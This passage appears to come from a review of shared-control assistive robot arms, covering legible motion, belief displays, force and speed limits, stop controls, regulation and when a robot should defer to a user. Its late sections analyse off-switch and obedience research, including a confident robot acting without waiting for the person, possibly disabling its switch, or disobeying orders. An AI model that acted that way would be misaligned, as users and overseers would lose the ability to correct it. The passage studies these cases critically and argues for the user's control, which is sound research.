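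There is little direct evidence of over-reliance on assistive arms. Farhadi and colleagues make a general argument about it, and observations from this field conflict. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants did not notice the robot taking over when its actions suited them, whereas the man who used a feeding arm at home watched it closely. Short experiments are poorly suited to studying over-reliance. In Krüger and colleagues' study, the robot made mistakes in four of the six trials and participants were told to look for them, so they had little chance to become complacent. A better test would let people use a reliable arm for weeks, then introduce a harmless error and measure how long they took to respond.

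### Showing the robot's belief through its motion

The main solution to both problems is to show users what the robot has inferred about their goal. One way is legible motion, in which the arm takes a path that makes its goal obvious, even if a straighter path would be quicker.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* describes software that chooses the arm's direction one step at a time. For each possible direction, the software calculates how likely a user would be to choose it if she wanted the inferred goal, and how likely if she wanted the goal most easily confused with it. The legibility score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. The software multiplies this score by a weight, adds a measure of progress, and picks the direction with the highest total.

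Suppose the bottle is 10° to the right of the cup as seen from the gripper, and likelihoods follow the earlier exp(2 cos θ) rule. Moving straight at the cup gives it a log-likelihood advantage over the bottle of 2 × (cos 0° − cos 10°), or 0.03. Veering 20° to the left raises that advantage to 2 × (cos 20° − cos 30°), or 0.15. Veering is therefore about five times as informative, and the arm still approaches the cup at 94% of full speed.

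In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets that lay in nearly the same direction. Halfway there, the simulation paused and people had to say which target the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they were right in 54% of trials, barely better than guessing. They were right in 96% when the assistance gave medium weight to legibility (moving in a way that shows which target the robot has inferred), and in 99% when it gave high weight. The high weight did not reduce their effort significantly more than the medium weight, and some people found it too assertive.

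Fifteen people then used a real arm, limited to 5 cm per second, to reach one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible motion reduced their control effort by 27% and raised their rating of how intuitive the arm's behaviour was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. Each reach took 1.2 seconds (12%) longer.

The researchers did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong, which is when the user most needs to notice the error. Legible motion should reveal the error sooner, but the user must also be able to correct it. In this system, the user's share of control can fall to 0.2 when the robot is confident and close to its goal. Even if the user pushed fully the other way, the arm would then keep moving towards the wrong object at 60% of full speed until the robot revised its estimate of the goal. Legible motion also can't show which of two objects the robot is heading for when one lies behind the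 other.

### Showing it on a screen or in sound

A display can show the inferred goal without changing the arm's path. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, added four displays to VOSA, their camera-based assistant. One drew a box around the inferred object on a tablet, and another drew boxes around all the candidates with a confidence score for each. The other two gave similar information by voice through headphones. The inference and blending were the same for all four, so any differences came from how people responded to the displays.

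Twenty-five people from a university campus put groceries on shelves and sorted recycling. With each of the four displays, the robot's inferred goal was correct for significantly more of the time than with no display, and it changed significantly less often. Belsare and colleagues use these changes to measure corrective input, though they only indirectly reflect what people did with the stick. The displays did not differ significantly on either measure, so naming the goal was enough to produce both improvements.

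People's opinions of the displays varied more. In the grocery task, 52% preferred to see all the scores. In the more cluttered recycling task, only 16% did, and 48% preferred the single box. Hardly anyone chose the detailed spoken version, and one person found it too distracting to concentrate. Some liked short spoken updates because they could keep their eyes on the objects. Trust increased significantly only with the single box in the recycling task. Belsare and colleagues call for longer studies of reliance and for tests with people who have motor impairments.

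Krüger and colleagues put the display on the robot itself. Its screen-based eyes showed a small mirror image of whatever the robot was looking at. When the robot went for the wrong object, this reduced the average time people took to say "stop" from 5.5 to 4.7 seconds, even though nobody had explained the eyes to them. An arm moving at 0.05 m/s would travel about 4 cm less before the user spoke. A feeding arm has no face, but a small screen near the gripper might have the same effect.

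### How a visible belief changes the user's input

A user's inputs mean something different once she can see what the robot believes. Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) report in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* that people are more likely to intervene when the robot shows a wrong belief and to let go when it shows the right one. They compared robots with and without a display of the belief, in an online study with 25 people and a study with ten people using a real arm. The evidence is stronger for letting go, because people gave less input overall with the display, but there was no separate statistical test of whether they pushed more when the belief was wrong.

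Hoegerman and colleagues built this behaviour into the robot's model of the user. The ordinary model penalises each push for the effort it takes. Theirs multiplies that penalty by the probability the robot assigns to the user's goal, so it predicts that a user will push hard towards a goal the robot has rated unlikely and push less when the robot has the right goal.

Suppose a cup and a bottle are in opposite directions, and the robot shows a 90% belief that the user wants the cup and 10% that she wants the bottle. She then makes one push of size 1 towards the bottle. With a rationality parameter of 1, the ordinary model treats that push as exp(2), or 7.4, times as likely if she wants the bottle as if she wants the cup, so the belief in the bottle rises to 45%. Under the new model, the ratio is exp(2.8), or 16.4, and the belief rises to 65%, which makes the bottle the more likely goal after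 a single push.

In a second study, 12 people used the arm for three kitchen tasks, such as fetching a salt shaker. They gave significantly less input with the new model than with the alternatives and rated it higher for control.

The same change makes a slip more serious, because one involuntary push towards the bottle would also be enough to redirect the arm. Letting go of the stick is ambiguous too. In this system, the robot's share of the movement grows while the user gives no input, and in *Legible Shared Autonomy* the robot takes over completely as soon as she releases the stick. She might release it because she agrees with the displayed goal, or because her hand is tired or she has started to cough. A separate button for handing over control would remove the ambiguity, if she has a second input available.

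## What protects the user when a correction fails?

Some safeguards work without a timely correction, even for a user who cannot move her hands. A designer can limit the arm's speed and force, let its joints or utensil give way, keep it out of certain places, and make it stop when it hits something. A stop control also protects the user if she can reach it, but stopping can be dangerous when a fork is in her mouth or a hot drink is above her lap.

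### Low speed and limited force

Kinova's wheelchair-mounted arm, the Jaco, has a top speed of 20 cm per second, according to Kinova's *Jaco Assistive robot user guide*. At that speed, with the 1.2-second delay from the last section, it would travel 24 cm before responding to a correction. The speed limit makes a collision gentler but can't prevent one. The arm weighs 5.4 kg, so its kinetic energy when empty and at full speed is at most about 0.11 joules, roughly that of a 100 g apple dropped from 11 cm.

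That figure doesn't account for the motors, which can keep pushing after the impact, so the arm also needs a force limit. *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Chang, Yow and colleagues, 2025) used a limit of 65 newtons, taken from ISO 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, as the most force such a robot may safely exert on a human face.

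The 65 N force limit for a worker's face comes from ISO 15066, which The Robot Report explains is now part of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots. ANSI, the American standards body, notes that the first part of ISO 10218 does not apply to aids for physically impaired people, although designers can borrow its principles. The limit may also be too high for the inside of a mouth, and it does not account for the shape of the object. At 65 N, four fork tines with a combined tip area of 4 mm² produce 25 times as much pressure as a spoon pressing on 1 cm².

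### A spoon that breaks off

Chang and colleagues built a 3D-printed spoon holder that snaps in a hard collision. It works without sensors, software or any action by the user. They cut a slot across the holder to concentrate the stress there, and printed the holder with its layers parallel to the slot so that it would break cleanly.

The holder also had to withstand the forces of a meal. The team measured the force needed to scoop uncooked black beans, which stood in for difficult food, and multiplied it by 2.5 to set a minimum strength of 25 N, which implies a scooping force of about 10 N.

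To find the breaking force, Chang and colleagues fixed holders to a weight and dropped them onto a load cell. With a slot 1 mm deep and three printed wall layers, all three holders survived a drop of 4.2 cm, one of three survived 4.4 cm, and none survived 4.6 cm. The reported strength of 65 N is the peak force on the one holder that survived 4.4 cm, because the load cell could not measure the breaking force of a holder that snapped. They acknowledge that the true breaking force is slightly higher, so the design they selected breaks just above the limit. A version with a 2 mm slot broke at about 45 N, which leaves some margin.

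The drop tests covered only sudden impacts, which the team considers more dangerous than slow pressing. But a slow arm may be more likely to reach 65 N by pressing. In a sample drop to check the test rig, a weight with 0.27 joules of energy produced a peak force of 75.6 N. If peak force grows with the square root of energy, as it does for a spring, the Jaco's 0.11 joules would produce about 48 N on the same hard surface, and less on a soft face. The holder would then break only if the motors kept pushing.

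Breaking also leaves the spoon loose, possibly in the user's mouth. If she can't use her hands, she may need someone else to remove it.

### Yielding and detecting a collision

Impedance control lets a robot arm yield when something pushes it off its path. The designer chooses the stiffness of the virtual spring that holds the arm to that path. At 200 newtons per metre, a user whose head jerks 5 cm forward against the fork meets a force of 10 N, compared with 100 N at 2,000 newtons per metre. But at the lower stiffness, the 10 N needed to scoop beans would push the fork 5 cm off its path. The arm therefore has to be stiffer at the plate than at the user's mouth.

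An arm may not be safe to push. In a guide to its Gen3 arm, reposted by Manuals.online, Kinova warns users not to try to stop the robot by holding it.

Collision detection involves a similar compromise. The software compares the force on the arm, or the effort of its motors, with expected values and stops the arm if the difference exceeds a threshold. A 5 N threshold would stop the arm whenever it scooped the beans, but with a 15 N threshold the fork could press on the user's lip with almost that much force. Software can use the higher threshold at the plate and the lower one at the mouth, whereas the breakaway holder has the same strength in both places.

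### Keeping the arm out of certain places

A designer can also mark off regions that the arm may not enter. The Jaco's software has such protection zones around the user, and they require no input from her. However, Kinova warns that the zones are based on the assumption that the arm's base stays fixed relative to the wheelchair. An optional accessory, the lift arm, tilts the base, and the software does not account for the tilt.

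A small tilt matters because the arm is long. At its full reach of 90 cm, tilting the base by 5° moves the gripper about 8 cm from where the software calculates it to be. Kinova tells users to be "cautious and attentive" when the lift arm is down. This relies on the user to notice the danger, although the zones are most useful when she has not noticed it.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

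A fixed zone lets the arm travel at full speed until it nears the edge, where it has to brake. A safety filter can slow the arm earlier. The filter is software that alters or blocks any command, from the user or the robot, that would break a set limit.

One way to build such a filter is with a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the robot is safe and reaches zero at the limit. For a fork approaching a face, the simplest choice is the distance *d* between them. The filter lets this distance shrink only at a rate proportional to what remains:

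approach speed ≤ *c* × *d*

With *c* at 0.5 per second, the fork may approach at 0.10 m/s from 20 cm away, but at only 0.01 m/s from 2 cm. If it always moved as fast as the filter allowed, it would take 4.6 seconds to get from 20 cm to 2 cm and another 4.6 seconds to get from 2 cm to 2 mm, and it would never close the gap completely.

At each moment, the filter selects the permitted movement closest to the command. Suppose the fork is 4 cm from the user's face and the command is 5 cm per second forward and 3 cm per second to the left. The limit at that distance is 2 cm per second, so the filter reduces the forward speed to 2 and leaves the sideways speed at 3. If the leftward movement was the user's correction, the filter preserves it in full, whereas averaging would have weakened it. She can also back the fork away at any speed, since the rule limits only movement toward her face. But the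 filter applies the same limits to her commands as to the robot's, so it can also block a movement she wants.

In Douglas and colleagues' simulated kitchen, where the arm had to reach high shelves and the backs of counters, a control barrier function kept the arm's motion within set bounds. This filter required negligible computation, and they designed it to also run on a real robot. A simulation can't show how well such a filter protects a person's face.

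Tests on powered wheelchairs suggest that the same safeguard may suit some users better than others. *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving* (Loke, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adjusts the driver's commands only as much as safety constraints require. Users consistently liked the system, and their driving input improved in many situations. But the effects varied substantially with the user's impairment, input device, task and time using the system.

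### Letting the fork reach the mouth

A strict rule against touching the user's face would make feeding impossible, because the fork would stop just short of her lips. The designer has to relax the rule at the mouth but keep it for the rest of her face.

One solution is to measure the distance to a point inside the mouth. If that point is 2 cm behind the lips, the speed limit falls from 11 cm per second when the fork is 20 cm from the lips to 1 cm per second when it reaches them. The fork takes at least 4.8 seconds to cover those 20 cm. This looser rule should apply only in a narrow corridor in front of an open mouth. Everywhere else, the filter should keep measuring the distance to the skin, so that a fork heading for her eye still slows to a stop.

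Once the fork is inside the mouth, the limits on force matter more than a limit on approach speed, which offers little protection. San, Ravichandram and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Safe Bite Transfer in Robot-Assisted Feeding with a Soft Head*, simulated a head with soft skin and a moving jaw, and varied how deep the utensil went and at what angle. Forces were lowest when the utensil went straight in and straight out, but this result assumes that the head stays still.

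That assumption fails if the user coughs, laughs or turns to answer someone. WAFFLE, the system that times bites from the user's chewing, also stops responding to her movements during the last 5 cm of the approach, so she then depends on the arm to yield or detect the contact.

### When the distance is wrong

The filter relies on a measured distance, which can be wrong. Suppose the camera places the user's lips 3 cm further away than they are. When the fork touches her lips, the filter calculates that the fork is 5 cm from the point inside her mouth, instead of 2 cm. It therefore allows a speed of 2.5 cm per second instead of 1, and would let the fork go 5 cm past her lips instead of 2.

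The designer could subtract 3 cm from every measurement as a margin. This would cause little trouble at the user's chest, where the arm doesn't need to go. At the mouth, it would make the fork stop 1 cm in front of her lips whenever the camera's measurement was accurate.

*Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* describes a two-armed robot that monitors the user's face and the utensil for safety. The utensil and the gripper holding it can hide part of the face from the camera, so the robot raises its camera during feeding to reduce the obstruction. After the first successful bite, it stores the position of the user's mouth and reuses it to save time. If the user then slumps 3 cm in their chair, the stored position is wrong by 3 cm.

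The user's movement can cause errors even when the filter has the correct position for her face. When the fork is 4 cm away, the basic rule lets the gap close at no more than 2 cm per second. If she leans towards the fork at 5 cm per second, it would have to retreat at 3 cm per second to respect that limit. A filter that treats her head as still may instead let the fork advance at 2 cm per second, so the gap closes at 7 cm per second.

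Force limits and breakaway utensils help when a correction fails because they do not rely on the camera. However, they act only after the fork has touched the user.

### A stop the user can reach

The Jaco's power switch is at the back of its base, where a user who can't move her hands can't reach it. Even if she could, it would make a poor emergency stop, because the arm falls when it loses power. Kinova tells users to support the arm's wrist before switching it off, which she couldn't do either.

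A stop therefore needs its own input, placed where she has reliable movement. Kinova's *Jaco Robotic Arm Brochure* lists six sockets for common buttons and a connection for an adaptive game controller, so an installer can connect a switch near her head or foot in several ways. Inputs that use the mouth are less suitable for feeding, because she can't use a sip-and-puff straw with a fork in her mouth and may not be able to say "stop" clearly.

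In the kitchen study that Douglas and colleagues describe, a jaw clench could cancel an action only before the robot began it. A system that also accepted a clench during the movement would have to distinguish clenching from chewing. A stop button in an app won't work if the connection to the robot fails.

The designer could instead let the arm move only while the user holds a switch. If she faints or loses her grip, the arm stops. However, holding a switch for a whole meal could exhaust her, and a spasm could keep it pressed. Some systems in earlier sections do the opposite and take over more of the movement when she lets go.

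A user may try to get away from the arm by reclining her seat. On some wheelchairs, one joystick controls the chair, the seat and the arm in different modes, so she has to switch modes to recline. Kinova warns users never to switch modes while operating its Jaco arm, because the moving arm could touch them.

### What should happen after a stop

"Stop" can mean several things to a robot, and the safest one depends on what the arm is holding.

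| Response | Fork in the mouth | Full cup above the lap |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | The arm may fall and drag the fork with it | The cup may fall |
| Hold still with the motors on | The fork stays in her mouth until she draws back her head or the arm moves | The cup stays level, but somebody has to deal with it |
| Back out along the same path | Often the best choice, unless she has turned her head or is biting the fork | Safe only if the cup stays level and the path is clear |
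| Go to a preset position | The route may not lead straight out of her mouth | The wrist may turn and spill the drink |

Kinova tells Jaco users never to return the arm to its home or retracted position while it carries liquid, because the wrist may rotate. If a designer made retraction the automatic response to every emergency, the arm could therefore spill a drink on the user. Kinova also tells users not to block the arm while it retracts.

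When a correction fails, holding still is a better default for an arm carrying a cup than for one carrying a fork, provided that the user can then lower the cup slowly to the table. With a fork, she needs a way to make the arm back out, even if she can give only one kind of input. Pressing the same switch a second time could do this, although a user with a tremor might press it twice by accident.

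In another of its guides, Kinova tells users not to handle containers of hot or extremely cold liquid with the robot. Following this rule avoids the most dangerous spills, but it also rules out hot drinks such as tea, which someone who bought an arm to drink without help may well want.

### Which rules apply to an assistive arm

ISO 13482 is an international standard that sets safety requirements for robots that help people in daily life. In June 2026, the current edition was still *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), and ISO listed the second edition as a final draft awaiting approval. Intertek, a testing company, has since advertised a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026", so the new edition may now be out.

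The public draft of the new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), covers much of what an assistive arm needs, with clauses on collisions, power failure, speed and force control, unintended operation of the controls, and switching between manual and autonomous modes. But it excludes medical devices, and Kinova describes the Jaco as one. The draft does cover a robot with several intended uses if one is within its scope, so an arm sold for both medical and general use might still be covered.

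In the EU, an arm sold as a medical device falls under the Medical Device Regulation, which requires makers to reduce the risk of errors in use and take lay users' abilities into account. It also applies the safety requirements for machinery where these are more specific than its own. The new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires that machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy can be corrected at all times to keep them safe. It does not specify that the user must be able to make the correction.

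The EU AI Act is more explicit about overriding. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to override its output and to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Cutting the power to an arm holding a full cup would not meet this requirement. However, the Act treats a medical device as high-risk only if an outside body has to assess it, so the duty would not apply to an arm that its maker may certify alone. The overseer could also be a caregiver rather than the user. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and they do not yet bind the makers of these arms.

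The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts eating aids and wheelchair accessories in class I, its lowest-risk class, and powered wheelchairs in class II. Most class I devices reach the market without FDA review. An arm's class depends on the use its maker sells it for. Neither class by itself requires the maker to let the user override the software.

### What injury reports can show

Medical device makers in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA, which publishes the reports. A single report can reveal an unforeseen danger, such as a fork that keeps advancing after the user presses stop.

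The reports cannot be used to calculate an injury rate because they do not record how many arms are in use or how many bites those arms have delivered. Users may never report a cut lip to the maker. Even a report of a serious incident may list "user error" as the cause when the user gave the right command too late or the device misread it. A lack of reports would therefore be weak evidence that an arm is safe.

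Trials are too short to show how often these robots injure people. The man who used a feeding robot at home ate ten meals with it, or about 200 bites if each meal had 20. Even if a robot delivers 200 bites without hurting anyone, the true injury rate could be as high as 1.5% of bites (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For someone who eats 60 bites a day, that would be almost one injury a day. A trial would need about 66,000 injury-free bites to show that this person could expect less than one injury a year.

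### Staff as the last safeguard

Users still rely on other people for protection. The Obi is a commercial feeding robot with a spoon, four bowls and collision detection, and it costs roughly $8,000 to $13,400 in the United States. The user presses buttons to choose a bowl and bring the spoon to her mouth. According to Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, a charity has bought five Obis for two care facilities in Victoria, Canada, and has received requests for seven more.

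Audrey Harry, a resident who lost the grip strength in her hands, needed staff to feed her before she began using the Obi. She says there is a certain dignity in not having to be fed. But the robot is for people who can chew and swallow without help, and they must be attentive enough to operate it, which rules out some residents. Sarah Rosen, an occupational therapist at the facility, said it does not remove the need for care assistants or nurses at meals.

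Staff watch residents while they use the Obi, and residents can ask for help. Staff can respond to choking or remove a loose spoon from a resident's mouth, which the robot's speed and force limits cannot do.

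## When should the robot question or refuse a command?

A speed limit or a forbidden zone blocks certain movements every time, whoever commands them. Within those limits, the software has to assess each command individually. For example, it has to determine whether to follow the command when the joystick registers a sudden hard push towards the user's lap while the arm is carrying a mug of hot tea.

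The user's push may be a spasm rather than a command, in which case the arm should not follow it. If she meant the push but the software can't tell whether she wants the mug at the near edge of the table or on the tray across her knees, it should ask. She may also be wrong about a fact. For example, her caregiver may have folded the tray away, and she can't see that from where she sits. The robot then has to tell her that the tray is gone, because if it only asked where she wants the mug, she would answer "on the tray".

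The last possibility is that she knows all this. She wants to hold the mug between her knees, as she has done before, and accepts that she might burn herself. The software has nothing left to detect, clarify or explain. The remaining question is whether anyone may stop her, and better sensors won't settle it. If the software misclassifies her choice as a spasm, she can keep repeating the command without learning why nothing happens.

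### Why an uncertain robot has reason to defer

AI safety researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the person can only switch the robot off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would have any reason to leave its off switch working.

The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the person, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to her, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's objective is to get her as much value as possible, but it doesn't know U. Its incentive to wait is

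Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that she lets an action of value U go ahead. The first term is the expected value of waiting, and the second is the better of acting at once and switching off.

Suppose the robot can bring the next forkful now or wait for the user to allow or stop it. Bringing it now has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10, because she may be about to cough. Acting at once is therefore worth 2 on average. If she always makes the right choice, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, since she stops the bad forkfuls. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a user, waiting is never worse than acting at once or not acting at all, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

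The robot's incentive to wait shrinks as it becomes more certain of what she wants. If there is a 95% chance that she wants the forkful, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5.

It also shrinks if she sometimes presses the switch by accident or fails to press it in time. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e* to the uncertain robot, which is better than acting as long as *e* is below 0.4. For the robot that is 95% sure, waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is below 0.05. The confident robot would therefore act without waiting for a user whose hand slips one time in ten.

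For a bell-shaped belief about U with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the incentive into two parts:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

The first part grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow the value of the action. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections were random, as when lightning trips the switch or, much like that, a spasm makes the person hit it.

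Their own model of human error is more optimistic than this, because mistakes in it become rarer as the stakes rise. That may fit lapses of judgement, but a spasm is no less likely when the tea is hot. Their example of poor judgement is a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. They add that this argument "clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability", since her reasoning is intact.

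That correctly explains why the robot should defer to her, but the formula leaves the reason out. It includes only the probability that the switch goes off at each value of U, so it doesn't distinguish bad judgement from bad aim. Unless the designer models slips separately, the robot may treat an adult with a tremor like the toddler. A better switch would also help. If it cut her errors from 10% to 2%, waiting would be worth 9.3 to the confident robot, and it would defer to her again.

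The off-switch game covers a single decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. A robot that could learn this another way might disable the switch, find out more and then decide. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot holds and any pattern of human error, and calls the original assumptions about both typically unrealistic. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) keeps the central warning that a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what an "irrational" person wants.

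Making the robot as uncertain as possible wouldn't solve this, because it would then have no basis for choosing which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that extra uncertainty loses more value when the robot has more actions to choose from, and an arm in a kitchen has many.

### When obeying serves the user badly

An off switch gives the person a veto. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at every step and may disobey it. They assume that the robot and the person have the same interests, but that only the person knows what she values. The robot can learn this from her orders, though she sometimes gives a poor one. They also assume that her values stay fixed and are a weighted sum of features the robot can observe.

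Suppose a user has ordered small bites 18 times and large bites twice. An obedient robot follows all 20 orders, while a robot that infers her preferences might conclude that she likes small bites and serve them every time. The second robot serves her better if the two orders for large bites were mistakes, but worse if she was hungrier on those days. Its model of her preferences can't account for hunger unless hunger is one of the model's features.

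Given their assumptions, Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys. They also prove that this robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot's advantage over the obedient one grew as it learned, and its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were right. When the person made more errors, the robot could eventually gain more by disobeying, but it took longer to learn what they valued.

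A robot that infers what its user wants can do worse than one that always obeys if its list of features is incomplete. Suppose an arm can pour 100, 200 or 300 ml of water, and volume is the only feature it knows. It pours 300 ml if it infers that the user likes more water, and 100 ml if it infers that she likes less. Neither preference makes 200 ml the best choice, and indifference only makes all three amounts equally good, so the robot may never follow an order for 200 ml, however often she gives it. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too much and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

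Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a trial period. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the preferences that best fit that order alone would have led it to the same action. The actions should nearly always match, because most orders are the best choice under some set of preferences. Frequent mismatches suggest that a feature is missing from the robot's list, and the robot then obeys. In simulation, this recovered much of the loss from missing features and did no harm when the list was complete. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

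One of the paper's robots acts on the preferences that best fit the orders so far. It makes the same choices even if it has misjudged how noisy the user's input is, which is useful for someone whose tremor varies from day to day. But the proof assumes that worse errors are less likely. A spasm that always pulls the stick to the left violates this assumption, and the robot could learn that the user likes things on the left.

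The theory also starts from the order that the robot receives. If a spasm produced that order, the robot isn't obeying the user by carrying it out. Erring towards obedience makes sense only once the software has some grounds for thinking that the user gave a command.

### What it costs to get a spasm wrong

Those grounds will usually be a probability, so the designer has to weigh the possible mistakes. Suppose the software puts the chance that the push towards the lap was a spasm at 0.8. Following a spasm costs 10, ignoring a real command costs 4, and asking costs 1 in time and annoyance. The expected costs are

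- follow: 0.8 × 10 = 8
- ignore: 0.2 × 4 = 0.8
- ask: 1

so the robot should ignore the push. If ignoring a real command costs 10, the expected cost of ignoring it rises to 2, and the robot should ask.

With the lower figure, asking is the best of the three options when the probability of a spasm is between 10% and 75%. With the higher figure, the range extends to 90%.

The arm could also pause, holding the mug still for a second to gather more evidence. Spasms often pass, while a person who means to push tends to keep pushing. Suppose a real command outlasts the pause 90% of the time, a spasm does so 20% of the time, and the pause carries a penalty of 0.2. If the push persists, as it will in 34% of cases, the chance that it is a spasm is 47%, and the robot should ask. If it stops, as it will in the other 66%, the chance that it was real falls to 3%, and the robot can safely ignore it.

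| Response | If ignoring a real command costs 4 | If it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 8 | 8 |
| Ignore | 0.8 | 2 |
| Ask | 1 | 1 |
| Pause, then ask or ignore | 0.62 | 0.74 |

Pausing is the best option in both columns, but only because holding a mug still over a table does little harm. If the arm has a fork in the user's mouth and she is pushing it away because she is choking, a one-second pause could do more harm than any outcome in those columns.

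The calculation also assumes the robot gets a correct answer when it asks. If she answers with the same unreliable joystick and 10% of her answers are wrong, the penalty for asking in the second column rises from 1 to 2, which makes asking no better than ignoring her. Asking is more useful if she can answer another way, such as with a blink or a head switch.

Someone has to choose these numbers, and the people who could do so have different things to lose. A scald may bring the manufacturer a complaint or a lawsuit, while an ignored command leaves little trace beyond the user's irritation. A company that counts only the harms it suffers itself will set the penalty for ignoring the user too low, and in this example any penalty below 5 makes ignoring better than asking. Researchers may not know the right figure either, since half of the 87 studies that Nanavati and colleagues reviewed had no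 participants with disabilities.

The user knows best what it is like when the robot arm doesn't act on her command, so she should at least decide how much weight that error gets. Instead of asking her to think in expected values, the set-up screen could let her choose whether she would rather the arm sometimes moved when she didn't mean it to, or sometimes stayed still when she wanted it to move.

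The 0.8 needs checking as well. When the software wrongly ignores a command, the arm carries on, and nothing in the record shows that she meant the command. A robot that estimates how often she has spasms from its own past decisions could become steadily more confident in ignoring her.

### Robots that ask

When commands are ambiguous, it is hard for a robot to ask often enough to avoid mistakes without asking about everything. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. If a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal, the robot should ask which one the person means.

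The language model writes four possible next steps, the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a score. These scores are not reliable probabilities, so the researchers calibrate them on several hundred example scenes in which they know the right answer. They find the cutoff that the right option would score above in, say, 85% of scenes. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option above the cutoff. If only one option is left, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

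This guarantees that the robot succeeds at the chosen rate if new scenes resemble the examples, the model has an accurate description of the objects, the arm can carry out the step, and the person answers correctly. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for human error.

In one experiment, a real arm sorted toy food according to the tastes of a simulated person, and the language model knew only some of those tastes. When the robot never asked for help, it completed 38% of the trials. With KnowNo it completed 74%, close to its target of 75%, but it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler rule with the same rate of correct plans asked at 72% of steps. Newer language models than the one in this 2023 study might need to ask less often, but a feeding robot that asked at a similar rate would ask the user about a dozen questions during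 a 20-bite meal.

Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, tried to measure how much such questions burden the person answering them. In an online study, people answered a robot's questions every minute or two, in some conditions while adding numbers or transcribing a video. Some questions were multiple choice, while others involved drawing a box around a piece of food or explaining why the robot had failed to pick it up. The participants were 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who restricted their movement to simulate them, and 89 people without limitations. The first two groups together reported a slightly but significantly higher workload than the third (0.40 compared with 0.36).

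The researchers used these ratings to predict the workload of the next question. Their robot knows six ways to pick up a piece of food and estimates the chance that each will work. It subtracts a pessimistic estimate for the best option from an optimistic estimate for the runner-up, and asks a question when the difference is larger than the predicted workload multiplied by a weight. If the best option has a 70% chance of success, give or take 10 points, and the runner-up 60%, give or take 15, the runner-up could be better by as much as 0.15 (75% versus 60%). The robot would then ask if the weighted workload were 0.1 and act by itself if it were 0.2.

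Nineteen people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, tried a robot that only sometimes asked them questions. The foods were banana, carrot and cantaloupe. The robot's task success was 26% higher than that of a robot that never asked, and it raised workload 47% less than a robot that always asked.

The simulations are less reassuring. With the workload model based on people without limitations, the robot scored 0.67 for task success, compared with 0.73 for always asking and 0.29 for never asking. With the model based on people with limitations and the therapists, it asked less and scored only 0.34. How far the score falls depends on the weight the designer gives to workload, but in this case, asking disabled users fewer questions removed most of the improvement in task success that asking provides. A user might well prefer answering an extra question to having the robot drop a carrot, and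 she could choose that if she set the weight herself.

A robot that asks for help can also reduce a person's workload, if the alternative is to watch it all the time. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking the labels it gave to objects. Each person did three ten-minute sessions. In one, the robot never asked for help. In another, it sent an alert whenever it had stayed almost still for 12 seconds or found no new ground for ten seconds. In the third, software trained on simulated missions sent an alert when the robot seemed unlikely to make progress alone and the person seemed likely to be able to help.

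| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts that led to useful help | n/a | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned rule did significantly better than the fixed one on every row. Workload was highest when the robot never asked, and some participants said the alerts saved them from monitoring it continuously. Trust did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people may find a fixed rule easier to understand because an alert after the robot stops matches what they can see.

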